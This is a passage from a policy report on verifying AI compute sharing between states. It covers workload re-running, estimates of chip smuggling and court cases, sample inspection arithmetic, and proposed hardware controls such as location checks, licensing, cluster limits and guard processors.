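Scher and Thiergart would do the re-running in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak, which they call "a tall order" for rival powers. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that the parties can secure together, and a small one would be enough for a sharing programme. Re-running 6% of the language model and university entries in the ledger would take about 44,000 chip-hours, or a month on 64 H100s. The provider and recipient may also find trust easier to establish than the United States and China would, because the recipient has already agreed to run its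 work on someone else's machines.

Reviewers also learn applicants' secrets. The NAIRR pilot's matching committee includes representatives of the companies that supply computing, so applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to withhold their proposals from those companies. A sharing programme could similarly let recipients exclude reviewers with a commercial interest.

Baker and colleagues would not rely on any one method. They propose six layers of checks:

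- security features in the chips, such as attestation
- devices that intercept traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work
- power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat them all. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. LUMI already has a modest version of whistleblowing, since it requires users to report illegal research on its machines.

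The full set would be excessive for most shared compute. Baker and colleagues designed it for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a 64-chip allocation in Malawi is too small to justify a foreign intelligence operation. Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that nobody has built yet.

### Delay and political pressure

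Prior approval can take too long for urgent work, such as a health ministry's response to an epidemic. NAIRR applicants can wait three months for a decision and up to three more weeks for access. But EuroHPC promises access within a month of each deadline in its current AI call for science, and the NAIRR pilot decides on small trial projects within two weeks.

Programmes save time by matching the review to the size of the request. ACCESS, an American programme that allocates research computing, applies more scrutiny to larger requests. EuroHPC has a "Fast Lane" for industrial projects of up to 50,000 GPU-hours and a separate procedure for larger ones, according to the German innovation agency Bayern Innovativ. 50,000 GPU-hours on H100s would allow about 7 × 10²² FLOP of training, seven times the size at which the treaty draft requires approval. A programme that adopted the draft's limits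 would therefore need a much smaller fast lane.

Politics can affect decisions too. CINECA warns that its policies may restrict access for citizens of certain countries. LUMI has to follow Finnish and European export restrictions, and its contracts with American vendors require it to follow American ones as well. A supplier with a say in every project could reject work that competes with its own companies and claim safety as the reason.

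Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A sharing programme could require the same approval for refusals, publish its criteria, and allow appeals to reviewers whom the supplier did not choose. Appeals would add to the delay, but letting the recipient reuse an approved program would avoid much of the waiting, at least for services such as the clinic assistant.

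### Work that is not AI

Whether the recipient passes depends on the weather simulation in the ledger, but most checks on AI training don't apply to it. A simulation has no model checkpoints to compare, and a host expert in language models may not know how long a forecast should take. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes letting the operator combine receipts for individual simulations into a single statement that the chips did no AI work that month. The receipts would still have to come from hardware that the checker trusts.

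Without such hardware, the host could run the forecasts from its own copy of the simulator. It could also repeat a few of them from the same weather observations and compare the results and running times. A 6% sample would take 39,000 chip-hours, nearly as much as re-running the AI entries. Alternatively, the simulations could move to ordinary processors. Scher and Thiergart note that a monitoring scheme can leave out chips it doesn't classify as AI chips, as American export controls already do. Moving the simulations would free the 300 H100s for other users and leave the host with 648,000 fewer chip-hours of simulation to verify.

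## Whether delivered chips stay where they were sent

A supplier that has shipped chips abroad can't walk into the data centre to check that they are still there, as the host can. Limits on the chips' use have little effect if the chips have been moved elsewhere. Diversion is the movement of chips, or of access to them, to a user or place the supplier did not authorise. Most of the published evidence concerns Nvidia chips that smugglers took to China after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips there in October 2022.

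### How many chips smugglers have moved

American officials publish figures only for individual cases, so researchers have to estimate the total. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two routes, one in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers and one in which cloud companies acting as fronts buy large lots. It ran the simulation repeatedly with different guesses about the number of fronts and the size of their orders. CNAS also found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

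The most detailed estimate so far is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It covers chips smuggled through the end of 2025 and combines two calculations:

- **Diversion.** Epoch AI added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in all. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected.
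- **Resale.** It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers.

The first calculation gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A single developer with 660,000 linked H100s could have repeated Grok 4's training in about three weeks, but the smuggled chips went to many different buyers.

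The table gives the estimates as numbers of chips. Epoch AI's total is lower as a chip count than in H100 equivalents because many of the smuggled chips were faster than an H100. ChinaTalk is a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
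| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.01 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.09 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on the CNAS work. All three depend heavily on the same few news investigations.

Epoch AI is most uncertain about what share of smuggling becomes known. Its central guess is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, 100,000 chips in known cases would imply 400,000 smuggled in total, while a rate of one tenth would imply a million.

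The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and no court has ruled on either. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but customs offices sometimes record the same goods differently, and the totals don't identify any particular shipment. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 individual shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It considers its count almost certainly too low.

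None of this gives a diversion rate that a sharing programme could apply to its own shipments. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But five American companies owned about 71% of that computing power, and they had little reason to smuggle. If none of the smuggled chips came from them, the smuggled computing power was equivalent to about a tenth of what everyone else owned.

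### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a chip-smuggling network in Operation Gatekeeper. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that would buy roughly 5,000 H100s. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

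Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, so this part of the case is proved. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from the case, the number believed, based on the plea deal, to have reached China. The Wire China reported that prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors say the network obtained chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries where no licence was required. A supplier that checked only foreign buyers could have missed the American ones. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) therefore advises sellers to consider asking for end-use certificates even when the buyer is American. The law firm also notes an allegation that Yuan helped to organise sham inspections, and inspection reports are unreliable if smugglers can choose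 the inspector.

Larger cases are still before the courts. In March 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against three people connected to the server maker Supermicro. The indictment did not name the company, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to another company, which passed most of them on to China. They specifically trace $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025.

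The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another indictment on 1 October. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports allegations that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 and that the buyers included the Chinese government. If the charges are true, the arrest came roughly two years after the last shipments.

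### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 (37%) unaccounted for. Some of them could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, so the gap alone doesn't prove smuggling.

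The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, according to a government statement described by MeriTalk. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and carried out an on-site check with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

The case drew wide attention in November 2026, after news reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China. China calls the spying accusation groundless. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that officials will probably refuse Megaspeed the licences it now needs. Republican senator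 Pete Ricketts asked why the decision took so long.

BIS listed Megaspeed based on risk, not a finding of guilt. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed with any crime at the time, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

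Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. In December 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected or reviewed its operations and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. The ministry later disputed this, saying that its visits were routine monitoring and that it never cleared the company, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Megaspeed has since hired a law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs.

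Part of the controversy is about who used the chips, not whether they were moved. NextShark reports that Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, an arrangement that American rules generally allowed at the time. A full inventory could clear Megaspeed of smuggling without showing who had used the chips.

It is also unclear how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that it will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases, because BIS left out a provision that extends such listings to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that other rules already cover advanced chips made abroad, and that BIS will now start from a presumption of refusal. Neither argument addresses the chips Megaspeed already has. Seventeen months passed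 between the on-site check and the listing, long enough for 1,000 H100s to do almost all the computation used to train GPT-4.

### Promises, registers and reports

The simplest check is an end-use promise, in which the buyer states in writing who will use the chips and where. Lying in that statement can be a crime, though the promise doesn't stop a dishonest buyer from getting the chips. For example, CNA's *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore* reports that Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading a supplier about the end user of some servers. Singapore's police are now investigating whether companies sent servers on from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to what they had declared in Singapore.

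A resale ban similarly gives the supplier grounds to act if it finds out about a sale. Chips in China can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a server with eight H100s, worth about $250,000, might sell for $375,000 to $500,000. A penalty has to be large enough and likely enough to outweigh the profit from resale.

The supplier can also withhold repairs. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying that the company does not support or repair restricted products, and that smuggling for large data centres is extremely difficult and risky. That probably deters some buyers, but the estimates suggest that many others accept the risk.

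A serial-number register lists each chip, its owner and its location. CNAS recommends that BIS require a notification whenever a controlled chip leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or changes owner. If police found a listed chip in the wrong country, they could trace it to its last known owner. But a register contains only what owners report, so someone still has to check it against the actual chips. CNAS also wants chips to help verify their location, which would require a control built into their hardware or software.

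Governments can check reports from data centres against customs records. In 2025, Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Since July of that year, exporters have needed a Malaysian permit to send advanced American chips out of or through the country. Importers still don't need a permit, so Malaysia may lack a reliable record of the chips that should be there.

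A law that Malaysia was drafting in November 2026 would fill part of this gap. It would require data centre operators to report who they are, where their facilities are, how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they have imported, according to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*. The trade minister said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and re-exported them without using them there.

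Electricity records would help to catch a company that moves its chips elsewhere. 2,000 H100s, including their share of the servers' other parts, might draw about 2.6 megawatts under full load, so a site that uses almost no power is suspicious. But if 100 of the chips were removed, full-load demand would fall by only about 5%, and lower use over a weekend could easily cause a bigger drop.

Customs officers sometimes stop a shipment before it leaves. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found AI chips worth about $13 million in 72 servers bound for re-export.

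All these checks depend on the government of the country where the chips are. Malaysia, one of the five countries under the new American licence requirement, does not enforce other countries' export controls but expects local companies to take them into account, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. On 10 November 2026, its trade minister said there was no investigation into Megaspeed's local subsidiary. Three days later, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether the subsidiary had re-exported chips. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reports that Malaysian police had been investigating the wider allegations since April 2025. Even a cooperative government may take a long time to give a foreign supplier a clear answer.

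### Inspecting a sample

An inspector with a complete register doesn't have to look at every chip. Suppose a supplier has delivered 2,000 chips and 100 of them, or 5%, are gone. If the inspector picks one chip at random from the register, there is a 95% chance that it is present. The chance that every chip in a larger sample is present falls with each one added:

**chance of missing the problem = 1,900/2,000 × 1,899/1,999 × 1,898/1,998 × …**

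The calculation has one fraction for each chip in the sample. After 58 chips, the chance of finding none missing is just under 5%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Detecting smaller losses requires much larger samples.

| Chips missing out of 2,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 |
| 200 | 29 |
| 100 | 58 |
| 17 | 322 |
| 1 | 1,900 |

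The supplier has to decide how large a loss matters. At 40% utilisation, 100 missing H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty draft's limit on training, in under ten months. Seventeen missing H100s would already be more than the draft allows in a cluster outside declared sites, and the inspector would need to check 322 chips to have the same chance of detecting a loss that small.

The 58 chips should be spread across different servers. Delivered chips usually come eight to a server, so 2,000 chips fill 250 servers. Opening eight servers and checking all 64 chips inside would be quicker, but if someone has taken thirteen whole servers, a random selection of eight would reveal the loss only about 35% of the time. The inspector would have to look for 51 servers to bring the chance of detection back to 95%.

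The calculation also assumes that the inspector chooses the sample and can see every selected chip promptly. If the site's staff choose which racks to show, the inspector learns very little. An empty slot may also have an innocent explanation, such as a chip that failed and went for repair. The supplier can make this explanation easier to check by replacing failed chips only after the recipient returns them.

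A larger sample would probably not have settled the Megaspeed case. If 37% of the company's chips were missing, a random sample of seven from a complete list would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. The inspector would have needed that list, access to every site and the authority to demand an explanation.

A visit also shows only whether the chips are there that day. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, one broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

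### How many inspectors a programme needs

Suppose a sharing programme has one site in each of forty countries and inspects each site every three months. That makes 160 visits a year. If each visit takes two people four days, including travel, the programme needs 1,280 person-days a year, or about seven full-time inspectors. It would also need people to maintain the register and follow up on discrepancies, but the total staff cost would be small compared with the cost of the chips.

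BIS has a much harder job because it polices many kinds of exports to buyers worldwide. CNAS reports that BIS's enforcement budget fell in real terms while its duties grew. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. The White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. A sharing programme that relied on BIS for inspections would have to compete with the agency's other work.

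### When the recipient is a state

The smuggling cases mostly involve private companies that allegedly bought chips to resell. A health ministry that receives chips as aid wants them for a different reason. If it sold them, its clinic assistant would stop working, and patients and staff would notice. The ministry would also risk losing the next delivery. The Chinese smuggling figures therefore don't predict what share of donated chips would disappear.

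Resale could still be tempting, especially to an individual official. A government that received 1,000 free H100s could sell them for perhaps $47 million to $63 million, while an official who sold a single server could keep several hundred thousand dollars. The temptation also depends on American policy, because Chinese companies have less reason to pay smugglers extra for a chip they can buy legally. On the day prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China.

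Small deliveries are easier to protect. The agricultural institute in Lilongwe with 64 chips would have eight servers, and an inspector could check all of them in an afternoon. The programme could also deliver a large allocation in instalments and inspect each batch before sending the next. The supplier would then risk fewer chips at first, but its leverage would shrink as fewer chips remained to withhold.

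Official complicity is harder to deal with, because the supplier may need the same officials to admit inspectors and investigate losses. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes a precedent involving other technology, in which BIS accused companies of buying American goods on behalf of a Pakistani organisation. BIS said the organisation had bought controlled goods for a government agency that oversees cruise missiles and drones. A state might similarly keep every donated server in the country but let its military use them.

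Chips can be diverted without being moved, for example if the army takes over a university data centre or a new government ignores its predecessor's promises. A serial-number check would still find all the chips in place. The inspector would have to find out who controls the accounts and what they are running, which requires much more cooperation than counting servers. A hostile government could refuse the visit, and the supplier would then know that something was wrong but have no way to get the chips back.

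The supplier could respond by stopping spare parts, repairs and future deliveries, which would gradually weaken the data centre as its chips failed and newer chips overtook them. But 1,000 working H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so the new owners could finish a run of that size long before a lack of spare parts stopped them.

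## Controls built into delivered chips

A supplier that fears losing control of a data centre could try to build its terms into the chips before shipping them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the chip) that reports or limits the chip's use. Researchers have proposed four main kinds. Location verification checks that a chip is near a trusted server. Offline licensing lets a chip work only while it holds a signed permit. Cluster limits stop a chip from exchanging data quickly with chips outside a fixed group. Flexible guarantees use a guard processor, placed beside the chip in a sealed case, to check the chip's work against agreed rules.

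| Mechanism | Reveals a move? | Limits quantity? | Tells workloads apart? | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Yes, roughly | No | No | Tracking software on some chips |
| Offline licensing | No, but a missing chip eventually stops | Yes, total use | No | Published design |
| Cluster limits | No | Yes, the size of each group | Only large training from inference | Proposal using mostly existing technology |
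| Flexible guarantees | Yes, if the rules require it | Yes | Possibly | Research |

### Timing a chip's replies

In location verification, a trusted computer called a landmark server sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

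**maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2**

Light travels 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the sender. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

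Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets such a reply. A circle of 1,500 km around the city takes in Singapore, Bangkok, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City, but no part of mainland China or Hainan. The supplier would know that the chip was not in either place, but not whether it was still in Malaysia. More servers would narrow the area, since the chip must be inside every circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that users close to a restricted country's border may need unusually accurate checks. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out a move across the border.

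An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed one up to make it seem closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could mean that the chip was diverted or that the network is congested. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, consider the method much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports their estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million (about the price of 32 H100s) over several years.

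The signature also helps against fake servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites the Supermicro indictment, which alleges that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. A replica has no secret key, so it couldn't answer a landmark server.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, but a chip can't reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, and smugglers often divert chips in transit. A programme could therefore require each chip to check in within, say, thirty days of delivery. If a chip missed the deadline, the supplier would know to send an inspector, but not where the chip had gone. Avellar and Grunewald similarly recommend using timed replies as the first check and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections.

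Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's key could answer location checks from a different machine in the approved place. Like serial-number checks, location checks also do not detect a takeover that leaves the chips in place.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers to monitor their own chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and would let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or any penalty for operators that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict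 guidelines attached*.

The data centre's staff install a program on each server that sends readings to Nvidia. Nvidia has published the program's code and describes it as read-only, meaning that it can't change the server's settings. The service also uses attestation, once a day or on demand, to check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. For those chips, Nvidia has to rely more on software that the operator controls.

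Nvidia's introduction to the tool explains the identity check but not how the tool establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server readings and communication delays. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN tried the tool before its general release, but they were willing customers who wanted to keep their machines healthy, so their trial is weak evidence of how the tool would perform against an owner who wanted to deceive it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s.

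A research council that receives donated servers isn't a neocloud, so Nvidia's requirement may not apply to it. The donor could still make using the tool a condition of the gift, and Nvidia offers it free to owners of its chips.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way of verifying where exported AI chips are. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the chips, but never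 put this in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

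The Act might not lead to any control inside the chip. Instead of timed replies, a July 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee as *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted regular site audits or, in some cases, a company's certification that its chips were accounted for. A clause in the bill also rules out reading it as a requirement for mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*). A kill switch lets an outsider disable a chip, and geofencing makes a chip disable itself outside permitted locations. The Act could therefore help a supplier find a diverted chip without giving the supplier a way to disable it.

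### Permits that run out

Offline licensing would let a supplier stop a delivered chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. A regulator issues each chip a licence, which is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's work). The chip checks the regulator's signature, records that it has used the licence, and counts down the allowance as it runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives another licence. A milder version could slow the chip instead.

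Petrie's example licence allows a chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last a little over six days. For a 29-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, each chip would need five licences, and the regulator could interrupt the run by withholding any of the last four. However, if the chips ran at their peak 8-bit speed, they could finish the run on their first licences. To guarantee that it could interrupt a run of this size, a regulator would have to issue licences for fewer cycles.

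The chip counts cycles whatever they are for, so a clinic's AI assistant would use up its licences as quickly as a training run would. Petrie chose this measure because every AI chip can count cycles and because he wanted only to turn chips on or off. He expects it to be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognise a particular kind of work. The regulator could ask about the owner, purpose and location before renewing a licence, but it would need other evidence to check the answers.

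Licences can arrive by email or on physical media, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. This would suit the institute in Lilongwe if its connection were poor. Power cuts would be a bigger problem, because in Petrie's basic design a chip that loses power also loses what remains of its current licence. The chip must record each licence it uses, and it may have only enough secure memory for tens or hundreds over its lifetime. If a chip could record 100 and its site lost power every other day, the memory would be full in less than seven months.

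Larger licences would fill the memory more slowly if the power were reliable, but they would let a forbidden job run for longer before renewal. The chip could instead request new permission each time it starts. It would not need to store a record of old licences, but the institute would have to wait for the regulator's reply after every power cut.

Petrie estimated that a firmware version could reach chips, including some already sold, within a year, and that a more secure hardware version would take two to four years. Public documents suggested the H100 had the main security features the firmware needs, though it wasn't clear how much secure memory was free. Those estimates are more than two years old. Nvidia has rejected the idea of kill switches in its chips. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting, according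 to Infobae.

### Keeping groups of chips apart

A supplier worried only about large training runs could let the chips run indefinitely but limit how many can work together. Kulp and colleagues discussed this idea in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart developed it into their scheme of 128-chip groups with slow outside links. On delivered hardware, each chip would have to refuse fast connections to chips outside its group, because the recipient's technicians could otherwise install faster cables.

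The limit works because training has to move far more data than running a chatbot does. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of corrections to its parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending it over a link of 10 megabits a second would take 31 hours, and training requires many thousands of such exchanges. But the same link could carry the text that 128 H100s would generate for users, which comes to roughly 3 megabits a second at about 90,000 tokens a second and four bytes per token.

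Better training methods would weaken the limit. If a developer could cut the traffic 500-fold, as in the small experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, the average delay per step would fall from 31 hours to less than four minutes. That is still slow, but a patient developer might accept it. Scher and Thiergart consider advances in such distributed training one of the main difficulties for verification.

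A group of chips can still train models by itself. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take months, but fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take only a little over two hours. The controls would also hinder some harmless work, such as a weather simulation that needs fast links among 300 chips.

I think cluster limits are the easiest of the four for a recipient to accept, because the chips don't need regular permission to keep working. The recipient would still depend on the supplier for some repairs, because a replacement chip would have to join the old chip's group. Scher and Thiergart think the approach is probably feasible with small changes to existing technology. But they assume that inspectors can physically access and monitor the chips, which is easier to arrange with a host than with a recipient that has taken delivery.

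### A guard processor in a sealed case

Cycle counts and network limits are crude because they apply regardless of what the chip is computing. In their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and colleagues propose adding a secure processor that can examine the computation itself. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-resistant case, and enforces rules the parties have agreed on. The guarantees are flexible because the parties can install new rules later without replacing the hardware.

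Suppose a supplier allows unlimited inference but no training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The guard could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the recipient's declared work. It could keep a running total of the training FLOP for each model and block the connection to other chips when the total reached the limit. The supplier might receive only a statement that the chip had complied, and none of the recipient's data.

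The guard could distinguish training from inference more reliably than power readings can, because it has access to the memory and data traffic. But someone would have to write a program that recognises forbidden work even when a customer has disguised it. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, both for software running on the chip and for traffic between chips. The guard also could not reliably determine a model's purpose.

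The guard could also fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it a single point of failure, because everything the chip sends or receives has to pass through it. In one design that Scher and Thiergart describe, the case destroys the chip if it detects tampering. A false alarm could destroy a recipient's chip, worth about $31,000, and local technicians could not open the case to make repairs.

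In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of these controls in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues listed tamper-proof cases and suitable devices for reading network traffic among the things still to be designed or found. They expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware around the chip.

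### What an owner can do with time

The main objection to all four mechanisms is that a recipient can keep a delivered chip in a closed laboratory for years and try to break into it with nobody watching. This is a much more serious problem with a state that has a weapons programme, which may have both the skills and the motive, than with an agricultural institute, which probably has neither.

Petrie is most concerned about cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips. Physical attacks may require expensive equipment and careful work on each chip, which would seriously hinder anyone building a large cluster. Software flaws are easier to exploit at scale because one flaw can affect every chip of the same model. The manufacturer can issue a fix, but the owner of a diverted chip has no reason to install it.

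The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* defends location checks with a similar argument. It concedes that software checks are easier to fool than controls built into the hardware, but says that smugglers supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is good for commercial smuggling but weaker when a patient owner needs only about a hundred chips.

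*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licensing as a way for governments to pause AI development, but warns that well-resourced actors might tamper with firmware versions. Baker and colleagues think suppliers might have to replace insecure chips before relying on built-in checks.

A supplier can make tampering riskier by putting chips in cases that show signs of tampering and having inspectors examine a random sample. If the inspectors found an altered chip, the regulator could stop renewing the site's licences, which would stop all the chips there except those the owner had already altered successfully. Built-in controls would reduce the work of inspection, but the supplier would still need someone to visit the site.

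### Chips without the feature

Many AI chips already in use have no such controls. Petrie suggests adding licensing to some of them through a firmware update, which the supplier could make a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. This would work best with owners who want to stay on good terms with the supplier. Owners who obtained their chips illegally would have much less reason to install it.

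For older chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which an exporter or auditor asks the owner at short notice to send back particular chips. An owner that has sold the chips can't comply. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, though a clinic would need spare capacity while its chips were away.

A new sharing programme can choose which chips to deliver, so it could exclude older models that don't support attestation. But a recipient may already own unrestricted chips. If its clinics run on 200 of its own H100s, 200 donated chips would free those H100s for a military laboratory. The donated chips would comply with every rule, but the supplier would still have increased the computing power available for training.

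### Who controls the off switch

Recipients have their own reasons to distrust these mechanisms. If a national health service runs on licensed chips, whoever issues the licences can threaten to shut it down during a trade dispute. A criminal who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone, and one who broke into the licensing office might stop it from issuing any.

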